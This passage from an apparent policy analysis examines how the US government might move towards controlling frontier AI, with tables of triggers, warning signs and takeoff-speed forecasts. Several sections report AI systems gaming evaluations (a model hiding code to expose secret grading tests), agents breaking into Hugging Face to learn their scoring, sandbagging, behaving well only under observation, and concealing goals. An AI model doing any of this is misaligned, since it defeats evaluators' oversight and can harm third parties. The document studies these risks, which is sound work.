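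The task force is also temporary and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has no law of its own to enforce. Representative Lori Trahan, another Democrat, objected that it lacked a lasting strategy backed by the authority of Congress.

Trump would be unlikely to delay a model for months because of an accident in a test. He rejects more regulation because he thinks it would hold the United States back against China, and iDNES.cz reports that he does not share the fear that AI could escape human control. But he might accept a larger role for the Pentagon if officials convinced him that it would help the country stay ahead.

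### How far did control go?

| Measure | Who leads it | What companies are supposed to do | Can the government enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Clayton and the national cyber director | Set up controls, audits and board oversight | No |
| October warning | The task force's four leaders | Report and fix rogue behavior at once | Not directly |
| Reporting system, still in preparation | Michael, of the Pentagon | Warn the government early about breaches and other problems | Undecided |
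| Law enforcement committee | Ferguson, of the FTC | Obey existing law | Yes, through the FTC and Justice Department |
| Guidance of 3 December | Justice Department | Limit and monitor agents, and allow independent testing | Only if prosecutors already have a case |

Intelligence and defense officials lead most of the nonbinding measures, while civilian agencies are in charge of the legally binding ones. None of the five measures gives security agencies access to a model or a say in its release, so the response to accidents has not yet reached degree 1 on the five-degree scale. The June order had already brought the agencies to degrees 1 and 2, but in response to AI models' hacking ability rather than to accidents.

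A company might still see a risk in ignoring the October warning. Michael has described export controls as a suitable way to keep labs in line, and the government had already used them against Anthropic in June. If the task force's leaders could get the Commerce Department to restrict a model whenever they were unhappy with a company, their requests would amount to degree 3 conditions. They are not known to have had a model restricted in this way after an accident.

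Such threats could also make the reporting system less useful. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which shares the lessons without names and has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. AI companies would be reporting to an official who has talked about penalizing them, so they might delay reporting an incident until they were sure it would become public anyway.

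The Super Intelligence Force is a little like the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*, since both bring together senior officials and the heads of AI companies. But the officials on the fictional committee help decide what OpenBrain does next, while those on the Force were asking six companies to hire auditors in December 2026.

A legal duty to report accidents would be the most likely next step towards control, because the charter already raises it. Sending those reports to the Pentagon or an intelligence agency would be a mild form of degree 3. Stronger measures would probably require an accident that had visible victims or reached a military network. An agent that shut down a hospital would put pressure on Congress and the health department, whereas one that got into a weapons system would give the Pentagon a reason to demand control over how companies test their models.

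## Which triggers can be seen coming?

Foreseeing a move towards government control means predicting both the event and the government's response. Many of the events come with some warning, because the company that builds a model usually notices a dangerous new ability weeks or months before the public does. The response is harder to predict. The government's most forceful step of June 2026, the ban on foreign access to two Anthropic models, came with no known public warning.

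### The event and the response

Hacking ability has been fairly predictable. Test scores rose from one model to the next, and OpenAI gave Astra its "Critical" label more than three weeks after warning that the model might have reached that level.

The government's responses to AI models' hacking ability were less predictable. In May, news reports of a possible mandatory review gave the public about four weeks' notice of the June order, which turned out to be voluntary. Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* against sorting warnings into successes and failures. The May reports fit neither category, because they were right about the subject and roughly right about the timing, but wrong about how strict the measure would be.

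The ban on foreign access came ten days after the order. If Emil Michael's account is right, even Anthropic had only about two hours' notice.

The legal route probably explains the difference. A new executive order goes through several offices, and people leak the drafts. Export controls already existed, so the Commerce Department needed only a letter. President Wilson could likewise take over radio in a day because a 1912 law already gave him the power. If this pattern holds, outsiders are least likely to foresee the measures that companies can't refuse, though two cases are weak evidence.

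Officials sometimes announce their options in advance. The Pentagon made three threats against Anthropic in February 2026 and carried out two. It did not carry out the third, to use the Defense Production Act, which would have been the only real step towards control.

### Who would notice first?

Lead time runs from the first sign that a trigger is coming to the trigger itself. The estimates in this table are rough and based on the cases from 2025 and 2026.

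| Trigger | Who sees it first | What people can measure | Likely lead time | Usual false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | The developer, then the NSA if the company submits the model | Success against simulated networks, and flaws found in real software | Weeks to a few months | A high score on a network with no active defenders |
| Biological or chemical weapons | The developer and its hired experts, or doctors and police after an attack | Written tests, attack plans, and laboratory trials with beginners | A year or more for a gradual rise in ability, perhaps none for an attack | A high score on a written test that doesn't carry over to the laboratory |
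| Theft of weights | The company's security team, an intelligence agency, or nobody | Unusual data transfers, and stolen files on foreign networks | Usually none, and discovery may come months later | A break-in or copying campaign that didn't reach the weights |
| Military use or refusal | The Pentagon and the company | Contract terms, deadlines and public statements | About seven weeks in early 2026 | Hard bargaining that ends in a deal |
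| AI-driven AI research | The developer's researchers | AI's share of the work, and how fast new models improve | Months for the company, possibly none for the public | Fast gains on tasks that are easy to check |
| Accidents | The company or the victim | Rule-breaking in tests, and near misses | None for a particular accident, perhaps weeks for a rising risk | Cheating that stays inside the test |

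The public is not the first to know in any of these rows. It depends on companies and officials to share what they know, and both may have reasons to wait.

The accidents of July 2026 show how hard it can be to recognize a warning. On 26 June, METR (2026) reported that it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In some tasks, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests used to grade it. Fifteen days later, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. METR thought they did so mainly to learn how their test was scored.

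The June report now looks like a warning of the July attack, but at the time METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's cheating was so obvious, because this suggested that people would catch more serious problems too. Many models cheat on tests without attacking anyone, so an official who had raised the alarm after every such report would have been wrong most of the time.

### How reliable are the measurements?

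METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve of how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

This method works only if the model fails many of the longest tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks METR was using in summer 2026. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR could therefore say only that Claude Mythos Preview reached "at least" 16 hours.

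Values below the limit can also be very uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Sol's result was even less certain, at either 11.3 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR trusted neither figure.

METR published newer results on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving quickly on tasks whose answers a computer can check but were weaker on tasks that take judgment. When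 METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

The longer tasks should let METR measure stronger models, but people have to grade the open-ended ones, which takes time and leaves more room for disagreement. Even the older method took at least one to two weeks per model.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were consistently too high or too low by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3.

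METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling about every four months. At that pace, a 2.3-fold difference in time horizon is about 1.2 doublings, so an official who uses a certain time horizon as a threshold could act nearly five months early or late.

Benchmarks may also exaggerate what models can do at work. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On METR's tasks, Mythos Preview had reached a similar success rate at 16 hours or more. The figures come from different models and kinds of work, but the gap is large. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that charts like METR's badly mislead people about current abilities and that the gap between the charts and those abilities is growing. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*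 that none of the six models Epoch AI tried on its own staff's work met Epoch's standard for an employee.

These results are a good reason not to treat a jump on a benchmark as proof that AI is about to take over AI research. But OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months, and officials can get figures like these only if a company chooses to share them.

### Tests that a model recognizes

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently. It might do badly on purpose, so that evaluators notice a dangerous ability too late, or it might follow the rules only while someone is watching.

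METR checked for the first problem, a model holding back, when it tested GPT-5 in 2025. An AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of this, and METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be doing so, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading. METR expected that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work. Reviewing a model's reasoning also depends on the model writing down what actually drives its behavior.

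Good behavior can therefore be hard to interpret. After testing Sol, METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Astra had a better record than Sol in OpenAI's own simulation. This probably means Astra behaves better, but the record alone can't rule out that it hides its misbehavior better.

### Thresholds that the public can't see

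The government's threshold for hacking ability is classified, so a model could cross it without the public knowing. Outsiders would have to guess from indirect signs, such as an unexplained delay before a launch.

A company's published threshold doesn't help outsiders see a trigger coming if the evidence stays private. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. METR published this assessment on 5 November, 16 weeks later. By then Anthropic had finished training at least two more models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

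According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's public report put the speedup below a factor of two, but the private version added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR judged that the public report understated the speedup. Anyone who read only the public report would have underestimated how close Anthropic was to its own threshold.

Even specialists didn't expect AI research to speed up as much as it has. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that METR's team had not anticipated a substantial speedup, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI research to go only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. They changed their minds after METR got access to unreleased models and internal data. Evaluators usually get much less information when they test a model before its release. For Claude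 Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days and used five tasks.

### Would the government hear about it in time?

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US government could detect three emergencies: an AI system escaping control after speeding up AI research, a foreign group stealing a model's weights, and users getting around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

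The first scenario by Wasil and colleagues resembles the situation in late 2026 in some ways. In it, one generation of models makes AI research two to three times as fast, and the next makes it ten times as fast. Some employees see a danger to national security but don't know whom to tell. Officials have heard that AI progress could explode, but they rank this below threats such as China. Wasil and colleagues wrote the scenario to illustrate a risk, not as a prediction.

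They recommended regular government interviews with AI company staff, a hotline answered by specialists, inspectors inside the companies, emergency drills, and pre-agreed triggers for a prepared response. By December 2026 the United States had partial versions of two of these. METR's researchers had worked with inside access at Anthropic but were not government inspectors. The June order set a threshold in advance, but only for hacking, and a model that crosses it gets an early government review rather than an emergency response.

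Newer proposals try to settle who should report what. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) would have company testers, hired experts, independent researchers and government evaluators report four kinds of problems: dangerous abilities, signs of lost control, security breaches such as model theft, and hidden flaws in a model's goals or training. It proposes a voluntary pilot, partly because CAISI, the civilian testing center, had no power to require such reports.

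Theft would probably be the trigger with the fewest warning signs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds that model theft and incidents in which a model acts against its makers' intentions mostly fall outside existing response plans, and that organizations lack clear ways to detect them or work out who was responsible.

Too many incident reports can be as much of a problem as too few. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says the definition of a reportable event has to be broad enough to catch unexpected dangers but narrow enough to be usable. Someone also has to read the submissions. The California report cites an estimate that CISA's mandatory reporting system for cyber incidents would cost billions of dollars over ten years, but says the benefits would probably be far greater. CAISI's small budget would not cover a system on that scale.

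### Indications and warning

Intelligence agencies use a method called indications and warning to judge whether a government is about to act. Analysts list the things an enemy would probably do before an attack, such as moving ammunition forward or canceling soldiers' leave, and then watch how many of them happen. No single sign proves that an attack is coming, but several together may justify a warning.

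Cynthia Grabo, who worked on warning for the US government for three decades, explains the method in *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), a formerly classified textbook. The United States developed the method early in the Cold War, with the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor still in mind. Grabo recalls that analysts using it forecast both the North Korean attack on South Korea in 1950 and China's entry into the war, but their warnings failed because hardly anyone believed them.

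The book's editor notes that others can use the same method on the United States. Anyone who wants to foresee a further step towards control of AI can watch for these signs:

| Sign | Where outsiders might see it | Common harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Security clearances for company staff | Job advertisements, or accounts by former staff | The company has a contract for classified work |
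| Agency personnel on site | Leaks or company statements | They are testing a model or helping after a break-in |
| A delayed release | A missed launch date, or a launch for selected customers only | The model isn't ready, or the company has its own safety concerns |
| A draft order | News reports, or lobbyists' notes to clients | Officials write many drafts that nobody signs |
| A budget line | Budget requests and spending bills | The agency is buying computers for its own work |
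| Contract terms | Procurement rules and court filings | The terms cover only the copy that the agency buys |

Some of these signs are already so common that they are weak evidence. Companies that supply models for classified networks, for example, need some staff with clearances anyway. If a company began to require clearances from everyone who handles the weights of its commercial models, that would be much stronger evidence.

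Draft orders gave the best warning in 2026, but they also caused a false alarm when Trump called off the signing on 21 May. Budget lines appear slowly, and money for secret programs may not appear at all. Budget lines could still give the longest warning of degree 5, because a merged state project would need buildings, power and staff. That warning could be lost if the government took over a company's existing sites. A degree 3 condition is a smaller step but can be harder to foresee, because it may need only a letter.

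### How much should one sign change a forecast?

Suppose, as an invented example, that the government has a 5% chance of taking a further step towards control in any quarter. A warning sign, such as a leaked draft order, appears before 80% of these steps, but also in 20% of quarters when no step follows. If an analyst sees the sign, the chance of a step is about 17%.

It helps to imagine 1,000 quarters:

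| | Quarters | Quarters with the sign |
|---|---|---|
| A step follows | 50 | 40 (80% of 50) |
| No step follows | 950 | 190 (20% of 950) |
| Total | 1,000 | 230 |

The sign appears in 230 quarters, and a step follows in 40 of them, or about 17%. That is more than three times the starting chance of 5%, but the sign is still a false alarm about five times out of six. If the analyst doesn't see the sign, the chance of a step falls to about 1%.

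The best way to improve the sign is to make it rarer in quiet quarters. If it came before every step but appeared in 20% of quiet quarters, seeing it would raise the chance of a step only to about 21%. If it came before 80% of steps but appeared in just 5% of quiet quarters, the chance would rise to about 46%. An analyst could get closer to this by defining the sign more strictly, for example by counting only drafts that name a signing date.

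Seeing a second sign that was as informative as the first and independent of it would also raise the chance to about 46%. But signs of government control are often related. One alarming test result could lead to a delayed release and a draft order in the same week, and an analyst who treated the delay and the order as independent would be too confident.

The starting chance matters just as much. If a known theft of model weights had already raised the chance of a step that quarter to 20%, the same leaked draft would raise it to 50%. Analysts should therefore take a sign more seriously when it follows a trigger.

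In practice, nobody knows these percentages. If the sign had appeared in two of ten quiet quarters on record, its true rate in such quarters could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. With the other numbers unchanged, the chance of a step after the sign could then be anywhere from 7% to about 60%.

Companies can also react to warning signs, which makes it harder to judge from past cases how reliable those signs are. A lab that sees a draft order might offer stricter safeguards, and officials might then drop the order. The draft would be recorded as a false alarm, even though the risk of government control was real and the lab averted it by responding to the warning.

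## How does the speed of AI progress change each trigger?

If AI takes years to go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, officials will probably face the triggers one or two at a time and respond to most of them with small steps. If it takes months, several triggers could happen at once, and officials would have to use whatever powers they already had. Forecasters disagree about whether the government would then take control suddenly or be too late to do anything.

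### Two measures of takeoff speed

Writers mean different things by a fast or slow takeoff. According to AI Impacts, a research group, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. By those definitions, a takeoff of five years and one of four months are both moderate, though a government would have far less time to respond to the second.

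In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At a roughly normal growth rate of 3% a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than anything in economic history. Christiano thinks a slow takeoff is more likely because, before anyone builds very powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse version that would already transform the world.

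World output would be a poor warning sign for security officials. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a case in which AI improves gradually but has no major economic effect until it is close to transforming the economy. Economic statistics would then show a fast takeoff, even though engineers had seen steady progress for years. A model that can break into most networks could also change military planning without any visible effect on output.

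Tom Davidson's measure is closer to what officials need. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, he asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. The table shows his odds, taken from *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. They assume that AI can do all of these tasks by 2100.

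| Length of takeoff | Tasks across the economy | Tasks in AI research only | Tasks across the economy, if full automation is much easier to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | Not given | Not given |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

The last column assumes that training such an AI takes about 100,000 times less computing power than Davidson's main estimate. If powerful AI is easier to build than he expected, it will probably arrive sooner, with a faster takeoff. Davidson warned that his odds were "very much in flux," and they are now more than three years old.

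Davidson measures what AI could do rather than what people use it for. He expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in about three years, but thought businesses might take about ten years to put it to work in nearly all tasks. Ability matters more for hacking and biological weapons, because a model can be dangerous before many people use it. Military dependence on AI would grow more slowly, along with actual use. Nobody has established whether AI can already do 20% of cognitive tasks, so it is unclear whether a takeoff by this measure has begun.

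### When do forecasters expect it?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, regularly updates its forecasts for the automated coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

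In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a forecast based on how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes them twice as fast, a gain of 100%. He thinks this gain doubles every five months, and that the automated coder arrives when programmers are 20 times as fast, a gain of 1,900%. On his estimates, that would take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

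The milestone's date depends heavily on the size of today's speedup. Kokotajlo treats 4% as roughly the lowest plausible value. If that were correct and nothing else changed, the milestone would come in spring 2030.

The group also forecasts from METR's time horizons and from AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the numbers for all three, and they admit they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

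They also compared events with *AI 2027* and found progress running at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. In late July, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A reader commenting on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task less than two and a half years away, or by early 2029. Lifland still expects it later, and agreed with the reader that the persistent gap between their forecasts was somewhat concerning.

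All the August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. If a trigger led the government to restrict AI research, the dates could be wrong even if the forecasters judged the technology correctly.

Other experts have expected a much longer wait. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) cites a survey of AI researchers who, on average, gave AI an even chance of automating complex knowledge work, such as AI research, by 2060, and of automating all human labor only in the 2100s. Critics worry that researchers who expected rapid progress were more likely to answer, which would make the true averages even later. But the survey is more than two years old, and the AI Futures Project reported in its first update of 2026 that AI programming had advanced faster than it expected, so the same researchers might give earlier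 dates now.

Different definitions explain only part of the gap between the forecasts. An AI could replace programmers years before it could replace lawyers, teachers and managers, but Kokotajlo and the surveyed researchers also differ by about three decades on when AI will automate AI research. The programming milestone matters more for the triggers because a model that could replace programmers would probably also be very good at hacking and AI research.

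### How far does AI get while the government acts?

The faster AI progresses, the more its ability grows before the government acts. If ability doubles every *D* days and the government takes *L* days to act, ability grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) in the meantime.

Anthropic (2026) announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), the June executive order gave agencies until 1 August to finish their hacking test and voluntary framework. That deadline fell 116 days after the Mythos announcement, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* suggests that officials missed it by only a few days for the framework.

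The table applies the formula to this response and to the American response to Sputnik. Kokotajlo estimates that METR's time horizons double every four months, while METR estimated in January 2026 that they double every 89 days for models released since 2024. The 30-day doubling time is a hypothetical example of a fast takeoff. The Sputnik rows are counterfactual and assume that AI was improving at these speeds while the government organized itself.

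| Response | Days | Growth if ability doubles every 4 months | Every 89 days | Every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview to the June order | 56 | 1.4 times | 1.5 times | 3.6 times |
| Mythos Preview to the August deadline | 116 | 1.9 times | 2.5 times | 15 times |
| Sputnik to ARPA, the military research agency | 126 | 2 times | 2.7 times | 18 times |
| Sputnik to the law creating NASA | 298 | 5.5 times | 10 times | About 980 times |
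| Sputnik to NASA's opening | 362 | 8 times | 17 times | About 4,300 times |

Suppose the best model can complete tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. After 116 days, the best model could handle tasks of about 23 hours if that length doubles every four months, 30 hours if it doubles every 89 days, and 175 hours (more than four working weeks) if it doubles every 30 days. With a four-month doubling, officials could probably still learn something useful about the new model from a test designed for the old one, but with a 30-day doubling they might not. To keep task length from growing more than 1.9 times with a 30-day doubling, the government would have had to finish in about four weeks, less than half the time the order allowed.

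Davidson gave a 10% chance that the whole takeoff would last less than three months, which is shorter than the time between Mythos Preview and the August deadline.

### What the formula leaves out

A model's time horizon, or how long it can work on its own, does not measure its military power. A model with double the time horizon might be no more useful to an army, or it might be the first that can complete an attack on a defended network. Officials care most about whether a model gains an ability like that, and a small improvement can be enough to produce one.

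Governments can also act much faster in an emergency. The Navy took over American radio a day after Congress declared war, and the June ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models reached the company three days after it published its safety report on them. Even if AI ability doubled every month, it would grow by only about 7% in three days. A government that can act by letter can therefore keep up with almost any takeoff, though it may issue a crude order that it later has to withdraw, as happened in June.

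The response time also depends on which response we count. According to NASA, the first American satellite, Explorer I, reached orbit on 31 January 1958. DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise* dates ARPA's creation to a week later. Existing rocket programs had responded to Sputnik while officials were still setting up new agencies to manage the work.

The starting date is just as uncertain. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Counting from then, the government took 158 days. If ability doubles every four months, it would have grown about 2.5 times in that period, compared with 1.9 times counting from the announcement.

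Finally, the doubling time may shrink. If the first doubling took 120 days and each later doubling took 20% less time than the one before, ability would grow about eightfold in the 298 days that Congress and President Eisenhower took to create NASA. At a steady 120 days per doubling, it would grow less than sixfold.

### The six triggers at two speeds

In a slow takeoff, hacking ability, military disputes and accidents would probably come well before AI could do most AI research. If AI-driven research caused a fast takeoff, this order would reverse. Research would speed up first, inside a company, and the resulting models would then bring new hacking and biological abilities within weeks of each other. The table is a judgment based on the cases from 2025 and 2026, not a published forecast.

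| Trigger | Slow takeoff: timing and visibility | Likely response | Fast takeoff: timing and visibility | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | Early, and visible as each new model launches | Gradual: tests, early access, limited launches | Soon after research speeds up, perhaps seen only inside the company | Abrupt: a ban or a forced delay |
| Biological or chemical weapons | A gradual rise, with time for laboratory trials | Gradual, and mostly civilian | Too quick for trials, so an attack may be the first clear sign | Abrupt after an attack, otherwise slight |
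| Theft of weights | At any time, and often hidden | Gradual: vetting and security staff | At any time, with discovery perhaps too late to matter | Abrupt if officials think the thief could catch up |
| Military use or refusal | Early, and often public | Gradual: contract terms and new suppliers | A refusal by a company far ahead of its rivals | Abrupt, because no other supplier would do |
| AI-driven AI research | Late, with warning from company figures | Gradual: reporting duties | First, and mostly hidden | Abrupt, or none at all |
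| Accidents | Throughout, with minor ones first | Gradual: promises and reporting | Perhaps few minor ones before a serious one | Abrupt if there are victims, otherwise slight |

The likely response to biological risk depends on how long experiments take. The best laboratory trial so far lasted eight weeks, not counting the time to recruit volunteers and analyze the results. If models' ability doubled every 30 days, they would become 3.6 times as capable during such a trial, so officials would have to rely on written tests instead. But growing a virus would still take as long as it does now, so an attack might lag well behind the ability to plan one.

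Faster progress would also make a company's refusal matter more to the armed forces. The Pentagon was able to drop Anthropic in 2026 because other companies sold models of similar quality. If capability doubles every four months, a supplier two months behind the leader has a model about 70% as capable. If it doubles every 30 days, that supplier's model is only about a quarter as capable, and the Pentagon would give up much more by excluding the leader.

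Faster AI progress could make stolen weights either less or more valuable. In a fast takeoff, a stolen model would soon be far behind the company's newest one. But a thief with enough chips could use the stolen model to automate research and start its own takeoff, and officials who feared that would probably require more than background checks.

Accidents might give less warning than they did in the summer of 2026. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a very capable AI with the wrong goals might conceal them until it no longer needed to, so the failure would become obvious only when it was too late to fix. In a slow takeoff, companies would have more time to catch such a model, or to learn from weaker models that hide their goals badly.

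The year 2026 fits partly into each half of the table. Progress was slow enough for Congress to hold hearings and courts to rule on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. But that dispute, Mythos, the export ban and the attack on Hugging Face all happened within six months, and the government dealt with each one separately.

### Would a fast takeoff bring a takeover?

Aschenbrenner expects rapid progress to push the government into an emergency project, because ordinary regulation would be too slow. Kannegieter agrees that this could happen but considers it dangerous. He argues that leaders who believe a decisive race will end within a few years can justify almost anything, including nationalizing labs, excluding foreign researchers and banning some large models. These measures could stifle the research and cooperation needed to make AI safe.

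Kannegieter argues that leaders only have to believe that AI is advancing quickly. A government could seize a company because of a forecast that later proved wrong, much as fear of a German atomic bomb drove the Manhattan Project.

Kannegieter doubted that AGI would arrive by 2027, but some of his evidence is out of date. He noted that the best model scored 43% on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which people averaged 84%. ARC Prize, which runs the test, has since verified scores of about 98% on the same version. This doesn't undermine his warning about panic, which may be more relevant now that forecasts of early AGI look more plausible.

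Others expect the government to act too late. In *Introducing Plan A*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, describes a new scenario in which the US government realizes in the late 2020s that it has no control over the situation while the race continues. Even if the government took over every American lab, it would still face a Chinese competitor and might feel unable to slow down.

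A takeover might also come too late to make the AI safe. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would not be enough to ensure that a superintelligence shares human values, even with help from expert-level AI. In that case, security agencies could have full legal authority over a company even though nobody could reliably control its models.

The two predictions are compatible, because a government can take over a company and still be too late. How far the government got would probably depend on how well it had prepared. Export controls and the Defense Production Act exist now, so officials could use them within days, but an inspection agency would have to be created, funded and staffed. A fast takeoff would therefore favor bans and seizures over civilian rules, even if officials preferred the rules.

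### Who gains from more time?

Kannegieter argues that even a ten-year delay would change the right policy, because a decade of work on AI safety and on trust between countries would make desperate measures unnecessary. The early history of the American space program gives some support to this view. ARPA managed the rocket work of Wernher von Braun's team for a few months before NASA took it over. With enough time, a government can put a technology under a military agency in an emergency and move it to a civilian one later, but a four-month takeoff might leave no time for that move.

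With more time, security agencies can also build up control, as both the 2024 forecast of soft nationalization and the Cairo Review predict. The June order already shows one way this can happen. It gives the final say to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian regulator, as Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out.

By October, Conner was calling the framework a "de facto" licensing system (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). It was still unclear whether participating companies could share their models with foreign governments. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that government involvement in choosing a model's first users could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*).

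Neither outcome is inevitable in a slow takeoff, because critics, courts and Congress also have more time to act. They have reversed security controls before, on radio and cryptography. Several slow years followed by a fast takeoff may be more worrying. Agencies would have built up secret tests, vetted staff and secure sites one at a time, each for a sensible reason, and could then use them all at once before anyone had time to object.

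A government could try to slow the takeoff. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each country would regulate its own companies, research data centers would publish how they train their models, and each side could disable new data centers if the other broke the deal. AI Futures Project gives this plan, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance.

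Kokotajlo suggests that governments could first require AI companies to use, for example, 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research. A civilian regulator could enforce such a rule, but the government would still be telling companies how to use their chips, which is close to degree 4 on the five-degree scale. Checking that China was complying would probably also require the intelligence agencies. Making time for civilian rules could therefore require more state control than any trigger has produced so far.
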